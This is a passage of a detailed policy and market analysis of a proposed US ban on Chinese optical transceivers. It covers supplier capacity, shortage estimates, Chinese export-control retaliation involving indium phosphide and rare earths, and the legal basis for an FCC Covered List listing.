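Coherent, the largest American module maker, had revenue of $2.37 billion from July to September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, according to *Coherent Now Sees Growth Above 60% and Its First $4 Billion Quarter* (Ehsan, 2026). Modules account for only part of this. Coherent (2026) reported revenue of $2.05 billion for the previous quarter, of which about $1.6 billion came from data centers and communications, according to the Chinese-language article *光通信巨头Coherent业绩与指引全面超预期* (李). Coherent also sells lasers to other module makers, including Chinese ones.

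The company spent $776 million on plant and equipment in the September quarter, up from $104 million a year earlier. Ehsan reports that its capacity to make indium phosphide chips doubled over the year and should more than double again by the end of 2027. Chief executive Jim Anderson expects quarterly revenue to reach $3 billion by mid-2027 and $4 billion in the following twelve months.

A buyer who turned to Coherent after a ban might have to wait, however, because Anderson described 2027 as basically booked out. Coherent has also signed a contract with an unnamed AI company for PhotonLink, worth about $20 billion over five years. Semiconductor Today's *Coherent launches PhotonLink integrated optics platform for AI infrastructure* describes PhotonLink as a platform for co-packaged and near-packaged optics. These products could reduce the need for plug-in modules, but revenue from the contract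 will not start growing until early 2028.

Lumentum is growing even faster, though it mainly supplies parts. Its revenue rose 83% to $3.01 billion in the year to June 2026, and components made up two thirds of the total, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum’s quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn*. On its August earnings call, the company reported record shipments of 800G modules and the start of 1.6T production, according to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会*. It expects demand for its most powerful lasers, which go into co-packaged optics, to rise sharply in the second half of 2027.

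Marvell has agreed to buy Lumentum for $115 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2028, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. Marvell would then sell both signal-processing chips and lasers to Innolight while competing with it in modules. That could give Marvell a reason to expand module production, but doing so might upset Innolight, one of its biggest customers.

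Cignal AI says that Broadcom, Coherent, Lumentum and Applied Optoelectronics (AOI) lack the manufacturing capacity to replace the Chinese supply. Broadcom makes many of the chips and some of the lasers inside modules.

### Applied Optoelectronics' plans in Texas

AOI is much smaller but has the most ambitious plans for American production. Its capacity for 800G and 1.6T modules was almost 200,000 a month in August, up from about 100,000 at the end of March. It expected to reach 650,000 by the end of 2026 and 930,000 by the end of 2027, with more than half of production in Texas, according to 卜's *美国光模块龙头AAOI电话会*, a Chinese-language report on its earnings call.

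The company has secured more than 1.6 million square feet of manufacturing space around Houston, up from less than 65,000 a year earlier. It planned to start production at a new plant beside its headquarters around the end of September, and to open more plants in Pearland and elsewhere in the area in early 2027.

These figures are for production capacity, and AOI's sales have been far lower. It sold $12.8 million of 800G modules in the second quarter. Even at an unrealistically low $100 each, that would be 128,000 modules in a quarter when its stated capacity was at least 300,000. New lines take time to reach full output, and buyers have to approve what they produce.

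AOI's data center revenue has since grown to $155.6 million in the third quarter, up from $43.9 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Returns to GAAP Profit on AI Transceiver Surge* (2026). AOI expects total revenue of $385–420 million in the fourth quarter, which would bring the year to roughly $1.0 billion. In August it was aiming for about $1.1 billion, so it appears to be slightly behind its plan. The shortfall may not be in transceivers, since AOI also sells cable television equipment.

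Applied Optoelectronics' management has also described a path to $471 million of transceiver sales a month by the middle of 2027, according to 赵's *AAOI二季度营收同比增86.4%，数据中心收入破亿*. Sales would have to grow to about nine times the monthly average for the third quarter of 2026 in less than a year. The company has at least found buyers, including a large data center operator with which it announced a multiyear agreement on 24 November (*AOI Announces Multi-Year Long-Term Agreement with Tier-1 Hyperscale Datacenter Customer*, 2026).

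Even if AOI made 930,000 modules a month, or about 11 million a year, it would still be well behind the market leader, Innolight. Innolight plans to add capacity for another 50 million high-end modules a year within three years.

### Contract manufacturers and federal money

Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, Jabil and Sanmina could in principle take over assembly for several brands at once. But according to Cignal AI, Fabrinet has told investors that widespread shortages kept its shipments below demand. Cignal AI thinks Fabrinet would need years to replace the three main Chinese suppliers.

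Federal support for factories is small by comparison. Coherent has signed a letter of intent with the Commerce Department for up to $50 million under the CHIPS Act, Electronics360 reports. The money would help expand chipmaking at Coherent's indium phosphide plant in Texas but would not pay for assembly. The full $50 million equals about 6% of what Coherent spent on plant and equipment in the September quarter alone, and the award is not yet final.

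Private customers are providing much more. In March 2026 Nvidia agreed to invest $2 billion in Coherent as part of a supply agreement, and it announced a similar partnership with Lumentum the same day. American suppliers were already expanding months before the reported FCC draft, so their growth since August is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban.

### What limits the expansion

Cignal AI says module manufacturing is the hardest part to expand, and that the main limits are assembly, testing and customer-approved capacity. Counterpoint Research similarly says Coherent and Lumentum have advanced designs but too little cleanroom space and automated packaging equipment, and have not shown that they can make enough good modules at the required scale.

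That last problem is one of yield, the share of finished products that pass their tests. Suppose a factory starts work on 100,000 modules a month. At a yield of 95% it can ship 95,000, but at 70% only 70,000, and the failed modules also use up scarce chips and lasers. The factory may be able to repair some of them, but repairs take up workers and test equipment. A new plant can therefore have all its machines in place and still produce much less than planned.

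Customers then have to approve the factory and each product. AOI told investors in August that a large customer would finish approving its 1.6T module within two or three weeks. Those weeks were the end of a longer process, and AOI had an advantage because its 800G and 1.6T modules use the same production lines and differ mainly in their final tests. A company opening its first high-speed plant would have to demonstrate more to customers before they approved it.

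Coherent's managers said on their August earnings call that the main bottleneck was instead indium phosphide production, according to CFi.CN's *AI需求爆发推动Coherent二季度业绩超预期* (2026), a short Chinese-language summary. The summary also says Coherent already makes all the data center lasers it needs, which is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck unless the limit applies to future growth.

A ban would not reduce the world's supply of lasers, which are scarce. If Innolight and Eoptolink lost their American orders, some of the lasers they buy from American and Japanese companies could go to Coherent, AOI or Fabrinet instead, as could some of the signal-processing chips. The Chinese companies' assembly lines and trained workers in China and Thailand would be harder to transfer. This supports Cignal AI's view of what would limit replacement. A laser shortage would limit how fast the whole industry can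 grow.

The parts shortage could still delay the replacements until parts suppliers redirected their deliveries. AOI said in August that customers wanted 20–40% more than it could supply, and 赵 lists signal-processing chips, the amplifiers in a module's receiver and factory capacity among the causes. Shortages of other equipment can also delay sales. AOI expected to lose $20–25 million of 100G module sales in the third quarter because a customer could not get enough switches, which it attributed to the memory chip shortage.

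The last obstacle is financial. Coherent's operations used more cash than they brought in during the September quarter, while it was also spending heavily on new capacity. A supplier that builds for a shortage loses money if demand falls before the factory opens. Coherent sees no clear risk of oversupply until 2028, according to Caixin's *Coherent数据中心业务营收增79% 预计光模块需求持续增长* (2026), though it has good reason to say this because it is trying to justify its spending.

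### Estimates of the time needed

The published estimates cover different tasks:

- Counterpoint Research says Western suppliers such as Coherent and Lumentum cannot absorb the volume of Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months. It does not say when they could.
- Cignal AI's estimate of "years" is for Fabrinet to replace Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine.
- The two anonymous equipment vendors who spoke to Fierce Network said a rushed operation in the United States would take two to three years. They thought that moving the entire supply chain there might take five to ten.

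The estimates are compatible because they cover different kinds of expansion. Expanding an existing factory in Malaysia or Thailand should be faster than starting one in the United States, and assembling modules in Texas from imported parts is faster than also making the lenses, circuit boards and housings there. A ban limited to Chinese companies would require only the fastest of these options. The estimate of five to ten years matters mainly if the government wants a fully American supply chain.

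None of these sources has published a factory-by-factory calculation. Counterpoint Research and Cignal AI sell market research to the industry, which gives them good access to suppliers but also commercial ties to the companies they assess. The two vendors buy transceivers, so they have an incentive to give long estimates. AOI, Coherent and Lumentum want investors to believe they can grow quickly.

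AOI's expansion in Texas is the best test of the vendors' estimate. If most of the planned capacity is working by the end of 2027, an American company will have built large-scale assembly in about two years. But AOI already had approved products and experienced staff, so a newcomer would probably take longer.

### How large the shortage could be

Cignal AI estimates that Chinese suppliers had about 60% of the $7.7 billion market for data center optics in the first quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 billion, which leaves about $3.1 billion for everyone else. Innolight alone had $2.6 billion, 32 times AOI's $81 million.

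Turning these figures into an American shortage requires several assumptions:

- All of this revenue comes from modules, and buyers can replace a Chinese module with another one of the same value.
- American buyers take 60% of every supplier's sales. This is close to Innolight's actual figure but a guess for the others.
- Demand stays at the level of early 2026.
- Buyers have no stockpiles, and the government grants no exemptions.
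- Other suppliers cannot increase production at first.

On these assumptions, American buyers spend $4.62 billion a quarter on modules, including $2.77 billion on Chinese ones. The table shows how much of that supply they would lose under each type of ban. The percentages in the second column are illustrative, because nobody has published a forecast of how quickly new models would replace approved ones in American orders.

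| What the ban covers | Further assumption | Supply lost per quarter | Share of American purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese modules | Imports stop at once | $2.77 billion | 60% |
| New models, at the start | Buyers need only approved models | None | 0% |
| New models, a year later | 25% of Chinese sales would have been new or revised models | $0.69 billion | 15% |
| 3.2T modules, before 2028 | Volume production has not begun | None | 0% |
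| 3.2T modules, in 2029 | 3.2T accounts for 20% of all sales, and Chinese companies would have had 60% of those | $0.55 billion | 12% |

The real shortage could be smaller, because Chinese companies could still sell to buyers outside the United States, who could then leave their non-Chinese modules to American buyers. Those foreign buyers take $1.23 billion of non-Chinese modules in this example. If all of these went to American buyers instead, the shortage under a full ban would shrink to $1.54 billion, a third of American purchases. Under either of the narrower bans, this exchange could cover the whole loss. In practice, only some foreign buyers would switch, and both they and the American buyers would have to approve new suppliers.

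A full ban would therefore leave American buyers without a third to 60% of their modules at first. The shortage would be severe but would not stop all construction. A ban on new models might cause a smaller loss than the table suggests, since many buyers could accept an older approved version. But the loss could grow past 15% as more approved models became obsolete.

The assumption about demand is the least realistic, because the market doubled in the year to early 2026. The other suppliers would have to meet that growth as well as replace the Chinese modules. They have 40% of the world market, and American buyers alone need 60%. Even if they sold only to American buyers, their share would have to grow by half. To keep their current foreign customers too, they would need 76% of the market, which is 90% more than their current share.

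If non-Chinese suppliers doubled their output every year while the market grew by 60% a year, about the rate TrendForce forecasts for AI transceivers in 2026, the share of the market they could supply would grow by a quarter each year. They could supply every American buyer after about 1.8 years if they gave up their customers outside the US, or after about 2.9 years if they kept them. If the market also doubled every year, their share would not grow, and they would never be able to supply every American buyer.

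Doubling every year is optimistic. Coherent's data center revenue grew by 79% in the year to September, according to Caixin, or 85% according to Ehsan. Lumentum's total revenue slightly more than doubled in the year to June, and AOI's data center sales more than tripled in the year to September, but from a low base. Innolight's market share rose from 25% to 34% in the year to March, so its competitors as a group lost share. A ban would send them more orders and raise their prices, but they would still need time to build factories.

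By the same calculation, a 3.2T threshold would be easier for other suppliers. If the government announced it soon, they would have more than a year before volume production began and about two years before widespread installation. They would have no existing Chinese production of 3.2T modules to replace, but they would have to be ready at the start of that generation.

### What American-made modules would cost

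One vendor contrasted the 5–7% premium that buyers expect for American-made equipment with the manufacturers' figure of 25%, and told Fierce Network that it was naive to want American products at Chinese prices. The vendor warned that if customers refuse to pay more, "people are going to find ways around that".

The companies' accounts provide a rough check on the higher figure. AOI's gross margin was 29.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 卜, and Innolight's was 45.8% in the first half of the year. For every $100 of sales, AOI therefore spends about $70 on production and Innolight about $54. To earn Innolight's margin, AOI would have to charge about $130 for goods it now sells for $100. That increase of about 30% is close to the manufacturers' 25%, but the comparison is imperfect because AOI's margin also reflects cable television equipment, older modules and the cost of starting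 new lines.

In the full-ban example, American buyers would have to replace $2.77 billion of Chinese modules each quarter. If American factories could make them all, a 5–7% premium would add $140–190 million a quarter, and a 25% premium about $690 million. Even $690 million is less than half a percent of what Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested in the second quarter of 2026, so their reluctance probably has more to do with bargaining than with their budgets.

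During a shortage, prices would depend less on production costs than on how much buyers would pay to avoid a delay. Jimmy Yu of Dell'Oro Group told Fierce Network that any disruption would sharply raise transceiver prices across the industry, not only for hyperscalers. Modules from Coherent's factories in Asia would also become more expensive, even though they cost no more to make. The 25% premium is a better guide to prices after the shortage ends, and it would apply only if the rules or the buyers required production in the United States.

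## How China could respond

China could respond to a ban by withholding export licenses for the crystal wafers used to make many lasers. American module makers can expand only as fast as they can get lasers, so this would slow the suppliers meant to replace Innolight and Eoptolink.

### The official position

In August, the Chinese embassy in Washington responded to the transceiver plan by urging American officials to listen to business leaders in both countries and stop smearing Chinese companies, according to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai's article on the market reaction, *“禁令”传闻下的光模块巨震* (2026). In a separate statement, which Cignal AI quotes from Reuters, the embassy promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused "material harm to its interests".

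The November statement was milder. The embassy complained that the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far and said China would "firmly safeguard" its companies' rights, but the part AsiaOne published contains no threat of countermeasures. A meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping was about a week away, which might explain the change in tone.

China's commerce ministry has been more specific about the FCC, though not about transceivers. On 5 August, the day after the first Reuters report, it announced several countermeasures, which the state news agency described in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026):

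- It banned anyone in China from dealing with Compliance Testing LLC, an American company that it accused of helping the FCC. The legal basis was the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026).
- It began reviewing exports of drones, drone parts and related technology to the United States case by case.
- It opened China's first national security investigation into foreign trade, which covers imported printers and copiers that run foreign software.

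The same day, China's certification regulator stopped American certification bodies from carrying out follow-up factory inspections for China's compulsory product mark.

The ministry blamed earlier FCC actions, including the July listings of robots and inverters, and a US decision on 31 July to add more than 40 Chinese entities to a forced-labor blacklist. It was probably not reacting to the transceiver report, since it could hardly have prepared these measures overnight. But the package shows that China tends to retaliate in kind. After the FCC restricted Chinese testing laboratories and drones, China restricted American certifiers and the supply of drone parts. The printer investigation rests on the same worry about foreign firmware as the American case against transceivers.

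The ministry called its response "generally restrained" and promised to respond further if Washington introduced new restrictions. It repeated the warning on 30 October, after the FCC voted to stop recognizing testing laboratories in China from December 2028, according to Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026).

Chinese state media argue that a ban would hurt American buyers first. Science and Technology Daily published *Banning New Chinese-made Optical Transceivers Is a Blunder* (2026) ten days after the Reuters report, and followed it with *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026). The second article objects that Washington has offered no evidence of a security threat, and calls the plan another step in a campaign against every stage of China's AI industry, from chips to robots. It quotes an analyst at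 Citrini Research, an American investment research firm, who called the restriction "nothing short of self-inflicted damage".

Most of the newspaper's evidence comes from Western research firms, especially Counterpoint Research, so it adds little to Microsoft and ITI's case. One of its figures weakens that case. JPMorgan reported in May that builders had not broken ground on 60% of the data center capacity planned for completion by 2027, and the newspaper partly blames shortages of power and transformers. These delays would make a transceiver shortage less severe, because a data center doesn't need transceivers until it has electricity.

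### What the suppliers told investors

For *“易中天”市值跌超1000亿元，美国禁令或扰乱光模块供应生态*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) called the suppliers' investor lines on 5 August to ask about the report. Innolight replied that it had checked and the FCC had issued no such restriction, so it would not discuss the effects. Eoptolink said it could not tell whether the report was true. The component maker TFC thought a ban would affect its customers more directly than itself. HGTech, the parent of HG Genuine, said it had heard nothing from customers abroad.

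None of the companies offered a plan, but several had been moving production out of China for years. According to Yicai's summary of Innolight's prospectus, the company had about twice as much capacity in China as abroad in 2024. In 2025 it could make 19.9 million modules a year abroad and 8.2 million in China. It sold 18.1 million modules outside China that year, so its foreign factories could in principle have made all of them.

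If Beijing retaliated by blocking transceiver exports from China, Innolight could keep supplying American customers from Thailand until it ran out of Chinese parts. To cut those customers off quickly, Beijing would have to order Innolight directly to stop supplying them, or block exports of the parts as well.

### What the markets did

Chinese investors sold heavily when trading opened on 5 August, but share prices partly recovered by the close. Innolight's shares in Shenzhen opened almost 14% lower and closed down 7.3%, on record turnover of 67.5 billion yuan (about $10 billion). Eoptolink's shares opened more than 10% lower and closed down 5.3%. Reuters' *China AI hardware stocks slump after news US plans to ban imports* (2026) notes that confidence in the sector was already shaky after a "savage sell-off".

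By midday, Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC had together lost 128.9 billion yuan in market value (Li, 2026, *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off*). But the day's losses erased most, but not all, of what Innolight and Eoptolink had gained the day before. Some investors may have doubted that a ban would happen. Analysts at the Chinese brokerage Guotai Haitong put the chance of a blanket restriction at almost zero.

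American module makers' shares rose by as much as 18% on the same news. Yicai reports that JPMorgan estimated a ban could be worth about $10 billion to American suppliers, but doesn't say over what period. If the estimate is for one year, it would equal most of what Chinese companies now sell to American buyers, and American suppliers could not make that many modules for some time.

The Chinese shares fell again on 28 September, after the Senate bill on national security systems. Huxiu reported that nearly ten stocks in the sector dropped by the maximum the exchange allows. Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC lost more value that day than on the morning of 5 August, even though the bill threatened far less of their business. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to how much harm a restriction would do.

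### Indium phosphide

An indium phosphide laser begins with indium, a metal that smelters recover as a by-product of zinc and lead. Manufacturers combine it with phosphorus, grow the compound into a crystal and slice the crystal into wafers, or substrates. A laser maker then adds layers to each wafer and cuts it into thousands of chips. According to *从磷化铟的故事看中国关键矿产出口管制* (2026), a commentary published on Huxiu, an 800G module uses four to eight such lasers and a 1.6T module uses eight to sixteen.

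China produced 70% of the world's indium in 2024, according to US Geological Survey figures cited in the Reuters report *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026). Its share of finished indium phosphide (InP) wafer substrates is much smaller, at about 10%, according to *China has plenty of indium but not enough InP wafers* (Wang, 2026). *China has 70% of a material AI needs, IQE’s CEO warns* (2026) mistakenly applies the 70% figure to indium phosphide itself.

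The 10% figure, however, seems to count only Chinese companies. The American company AXT, the world's second-largest substrate maker, manufactures most of its indium phosphide wafers in China. Huxiu puts its market share at 30–40%. Adding AXT's Chinese output would raise the share of substrates that need a Chinese export license to perhaps 40%. Sumitomo Electric of Japan, the market leader, told Reuters that the controls had not affected its production.

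China's controls date from February 2025, when the commerce ministry and the customs administration issued Announcement No. 10. It covers indium phosphide, two indium compounds used to grow layers on the wafers, and the related production technology (Zhou, 2026, *The Material Crunch*). Exporters must apply for permits, so officials can slow shipments without declaring a ban. AXT's Chinese subsidiary got its first permits only in June 2025. Almost a year later, AXT had a large backlog of orders and still described permits as its most significant challenge.

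AXT is a major supplier to Coherent. In May 2026 Coherent's chief executive, Jim Anderson, joined the business delegation on Trump's trip to China, partly to raise the license delays, three people told Reuters. Trade negotiators had also discussed the delays before the summit. Later that month China approved a new batch of exports, but suppliers said the relief was limited, according to *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026). The timing suggests that Beijing treats the licenses as something to bargain with, though neither government has announced a deal on them.

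By August, China had eased some controls on substrates, but Liu still found a severe shortage, with buyers signing long contracts to reserve supply (*Long-term contracts tie up InP capacity due to data center optics demand*, 2026).

Chen and Mo report that the average 6-inch wafer costs about $5,000, up 250% since the controls began, which implies an earlier price of roughly $1,400. The price of indium outside China rose from 2,800 to 4,950 yuan per kilogram, according to the Huxiu commentary. The controls are only partly responsible for these increases, because demand from AI data centers was growing quickly at the same time.

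Higher prices alone would do little damage. If a wafer costs $5,000 and yields 5,000 working lasers, the substrate adds $1 to the cost of each laser, or $16 to a 1.6T module with sixteen lasers. A missing permit would be much more serious, because the laser maker would have no wafer to work on. New substrate plants usually take two to three years to start production, and Sumitomo uses much of its own output.

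Paul Triolo of the consulting firm Albright Stonebridge Group told Reuters that Beijing can slow exports of such materials or attach conditions to them instead of blocking finished optical products. This would suit China in a dispute over transceivers because it could let Innolight keep selling modules wherever the law allowed while making it harder for Coherent to build more.

### Rare earths in optical isolators

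Isolators, which keep reflected light out of the laser, depend on rare earths. Inside each one, a magnet and a crystal rotate the light's polarization (the direction in which the wave vibrates), and a filter then blocks light traveling back toward the laser. The crystal is usually a garnet that contains rare earths, and the magnet often contains samarium, another rare earth.

In April 2025 China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths, including samarium, gadolinium and terbium. It announced broader controls that October, then suspended them under the trade truce. Chen and Mo report that the rare-earth curbs disrupted car, semiconductor and aircraft production around the world.

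Cignal AI calls China's rare earth controls "a strong card" that could cut off access to isolators and severely restrict production based on indium phosphide. An isolator cutoff is plausible because the industry buys many of its passive parts from China. The threat to indium phosphide production depends mainly on separate controls on that material, since indium is not a rare earth. There appear to be no published figures for China's share of the isolator supply or for how much the controls have raised isolator prices, so it is hard to say how soon a cutoff would stop module production.

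### Would the threat deter a ban, or justify one?

Opponents can argue that a ban would leave the United States more exposed to retaliation, because American buyers would depend on Coherent and other companies whose materials require Chinese export licenses. Supporters can reply that China restricted indium phosphide eighteen months before the first reports of a transceiver ban, and that dropping the ban would not remove those controls. They can add that the need for Chinese permits shows how much leverage China already has.

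A ban on modules would not reduce China's leverage, though supporters are right that it exists. The ban would not add wafer or isolator production outside China, and it would increase demand for these parts from the companies least able to wait. The supporters' argument is a better reason to build substrate plants first. If that takes two to three years, new supply could arrive around the time 3.2T modules come into wide use in 2029, which favors the later threshold over an immediate ban.

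A full ban would also leave China with less to lose by retaliating, if it took away Innolight's US revenue. Innolight earns most of its revenue in the United States, which gives Beijing a strong reason to hold back at present. A ban on only 3.2T modules would leave that revenue in place for several years, and Beijing would still want to protect it. A shortage of substrates would also hurt Innolight and Eoptolink, because they rely on foreign lasers. Cignal AI describes the situation as "mutually assured destruction".

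Washington could retaliate in turn by blocking exports of the signal-processing chips that Marvell and Broadcom sell to Chinese module makers. That would stop the Chinese companies from making most of their fast modules, including any that American data centers still needed.

### What the trade truce protects

Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, a day before its side of the truce was due to expire, China extended it until 10 January 2027. China is still suspending a 24% tariff on American goods, its measures against companies on two blacklists, and export controls on certain critical minerals, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026), a Reuters report. The pause includes rare earths, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Ma's *China extends pause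 on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that the United States extended its suspension of a rule that would apply export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

China kept its export licensing for indium phosphide after the truce, and the licensing continued to delay AXT's exports in 2026. The truce does suspend China's broader rare-earth controls, but China could restore them if the truce collapsed.

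China's commerce ministry says the FCC's actions violate what the two leaders agreed. The FCC listed drones, routers, inverters and robots while the truce was in force, and China extended the truce ten days after the vote on testing laboratories. Beijing has so far responded with narrow measures of its own. It might respond more forcefully to a ban on transceivers, because Innolight's American sales alone were running at about $7 billion a year in early 2026.

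The White House also has a larger deal to protect. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments proposed $60 billion of reciprocal tariff cuts, including cuts on American farm goods, but have not finalized them. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on rare earths. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente.

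If the FCC met its goal of publishing the transceiver measure in 2026, the ban would appear just as the two governments were deciding whether to renew the truce. The White House therefore has a reason to delay the measure until at least mid-January, and longer if the tariff talks continue.

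## Whether the law allows such a ban

The FCC has a plausible legal basis for adding Chinese transceivers to the Covered List, but no court has decided whether it can list a whole category of equipment based on where it is made. A listing also might not block plug-in modules in practice, because it would take away FCC approval, which they may not need.

### Whether a transceiver is "communications equipment"

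Under the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019*, the FCC can list only communications equipment and services. The Act defines these as equipment and services "essential to the provision of advanced communications service", which roughly means broadband. Optical transceivers in telecom networks easily fit this definition because carriers cannot run fiber networks without them, but the modules that link racks of accelerators in an AI cluster do not provide broadband.

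Much depends on whether the definition applies to a type of equipment or to each use of it, and the FCC's rules apply it to types. They cover any equipment used in broadband networks if it has electronic components, and carriers use many of the same kinds of module as hyperscalers. The objection would be stronger against a ban on only 3.2T modules, since AI data centers would probably be almost the only buyers at first.

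Hikvision and Dahua, two Chinese camera makers on the list, made this argument to a federal appeals court in December 2023. Their lawyers said that security cameras are not "essential" to broadband, according to Communications Litigation Today's *D.C. Circuit Judges Appear Skeptical of Chinese Video Surveillance Manufacturers* (2023). The court decided the case on other grounds. Transceivers are much more closely connected to broadband than cameras are, so the FCC would find a ban on them easier to justify.

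### What the equipment must be capable of

Listed equipment must also meet at least one of three tests:

- **It can route or redirect users' traffic, or permit "visibility into any user data" it handles.** An ordinary module can hardly do either, but the government could reply that a specially built one can.
- **It can cause a broadband provider's network "to be disrupted remotely".** A module can turn off its own laser, though perhaps not on a remote command. The network must also belong to a company that provides broadband to American customers, which rules out many AI clusters.
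- **It can "otherwise" pose an unacceptable risk to national security or people's safety.** This is the easiest test for the government to meet.

In comments to the FCC in March 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation interpreted these tests broadly, arguing that the drone maker DJI meets all three and its competitor Autel meets at least two.

A court might read the third test more narrowly. Judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list to cover only things similar to the specific ones before it. On that reading, the risk of depending on Chinese suppliers would fit the test poorly, because an export cutoff does harm by stopping deliveries, not through anything a delivered module can do. The security finding on drones still relied partly on dependence, but no court has ruled on whether that is a valid reason.

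Officials who want a listing to hold up in court therefore have an incentive to emphasize spying and sabotage, even though there is much stronger evidence that the United States depends on Chinese transceivers than that anyone has tampered with them.

### Listing by place of production

The FCC must list equipment that "is produced or provided by any entity" if a security body finds that equipment from "such entity" poses an unacceptable risk. A challenger would argue that "such entity" means a particular company, so the security body must assess individual suppliers and cannot declare everything made abroad an unacceptable risk.

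The government can answer that "any entity" has no limit, so if all foreign-made transceivers are dangerous, those from each foreign factory's owner are too. It can also point to the next part of the law, which tells the FCC to list "any communications equipment or service" that poses such a risk and does not mention who produced it. But the earlier part allows a listing "if and only if" its conditions are met, and the government's reading gives the words "such entity" little effect. The FCC's December 2025 notice on drones may also help challengers, because it describes the equipment as identified "by place of production, not by entity".

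CCIA, ITI and six other trade associations objected to the router listing on different grounds. In a letter of 20 May 2026, they told the FCC's chairman that Congress did not intend the law to ban whole product categories "without a clear foreign adversary nexus". They called the listing "significantly beyond the scope" of the FCC's authority because it treats allies as potential adversaries.

The letter cites no provision that requires a connection to an adversary, and the section on the Covered List contains none. The Act defines "foreign adversary" only for a separate program that shares security information with trusted suppliers. A court could conclude that Congress knew how to write such a limit and chose not to include it in the Covered List section. The argument would also fail against a ban on Chinese modules alone, since the US government treats China as an adversary. Challengers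 have a better case based on the wording about "such entity".

The government will probably reply, as the FCC usually does, that the FCC has no discretion once it receives a proper finding. This is a good answer to a complaint that the FCC misjudged the danger, but not to a claim that the law never authorized findings about whole categories.

Judges would have to decide for themselves what the law means, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024 that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Courts still tend to defer to the executive branch on whether something endangers national security, so a challenge to the agency's reading of the law would have a better chance than a challenge to its finding that the transceivers are a security risk.

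Officials could avoid the problem by naming Innolight and Eoptolink. Listing all foreign-made transceivers is legally the riskier choice.

### Whether a module needs its own approval

A listing keeps a product out of the country only if the product needs an equipment authorization. Most devices with digital circuits need one, but the FCC does not require a separate authorization for every part of a device.

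Its rules for digital equipment distinguish between peripherals and subassemblies. A peripheral can be a separate device or a part that connects a machine to other equipment by cable, such as a network card. A peripheral needs an authorization, and for business equipment a Supplier's Declaration of Conformity is enough. A subassembly is a part entirely inside another device. It generally needs no authorization of its own, because the manufacturer of the finished device is responsible for the whole device.

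A transceiver looks more like a peripheral. It connects a switch or server to other equipment by cable, and one end stays exposed at the port. Most likely, then, a module needs authorization but its supplier can self-declare it. However, the definition of a peripheral refers to exchanging data with a computer's central processor, which does not describe a module in a switch very well. The rules do not mention optical transceivers, and the FCC has not publicly said how it would classify them for this purpose.

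If the FCC treated modules as subassemblies, the effect of a ban would depend on its form:

- **Named companies.** The FCC's 2022 rules withdrew exemptions for equipment from companies on the Covered List. A listing of Innolight could therefore still block its modules, though Innolight might argue that a subassembly was never a device that needed an exemption.
- **All foreign production.** The drone notice says that several rules for named companies do not apply to equipment listed by location. A foreign-made module shipped by itself might then need no authorization, so the listing would have nothing to withhold. A new switch with the module installed would need authorization, but the July order on components would not block it, because that order covers only parts from named companies.

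The drone entry includes batteries and motors, so the FCC evidently thinks the list can include parts as well as complete devices. But listing a part does not by itself create an approval requirement for it.

FCC 26-50 could close most of this gap because it proposes to require certification for listed categories, in place of both exemptions and suppliers' declarations. If the FCC adopted that rule and applied it to transceivers, it could refuse to certify new foreign modules. The final wording would have to make clear that a plug-in module counts as a device. Without that rule, naming the companies would be the surer way to stop Chinese modules at the border.

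### What the Hikvision decision settled

The leading court decision on the Covered List is from April 2024. The FCC had listed Hikvision's and Dahua's cameras in March 2021, and in November 2022 it stopped authorizing them for certain security uses. The companies argued that the cameras had never belonged on the list.

In *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (Pan, 2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies, rejected that argument. The court held that when Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act in November 2021, knowing the cameras were on the list, it ratified the list's contents at that time.

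This reasoning would not protect a transceiver entry, which would come at least five years later. In a footnote, the court declined to take a position on the companies' arguments about the FCC's authority under the 2019 Act. The decision does make it harder to challenge the FCC's refusal to authorize listed equipment, because Congress clearly required that refusal. A transceiver maker would have to show that its products should not be on the list.

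The camera makers won a smaller victory on the scope of the ban. The ban applied to cameras that guard "critical infrastructure", which the FCC had defined to include anything "connected to" 16 sectors of the economy or 55 national functions. The FCC failed to rebut the companies' claim that this could include coffee shops and dry cleaners, and the court threw out the definition. A transceiver maker could likewise fail to overturn a listing but succeed in challenging a vague or overly broad definition within it.

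A second Hikvision case, filed in December 2025, was still pending in the same court in June 2026, according to the FCC. It challenges the order that created the procedure for banning imports of models the FCC has already approved. Hikvision argues that Congress never gave the agency this power (Dreid, 2026, *FCC Overstepping Authority In Device Denials, Hikvision Says*). If Hikvision wins this argument, American buyers could rely on approved Chinese transceivers with much more confidence.

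### The challenge to the drone listing

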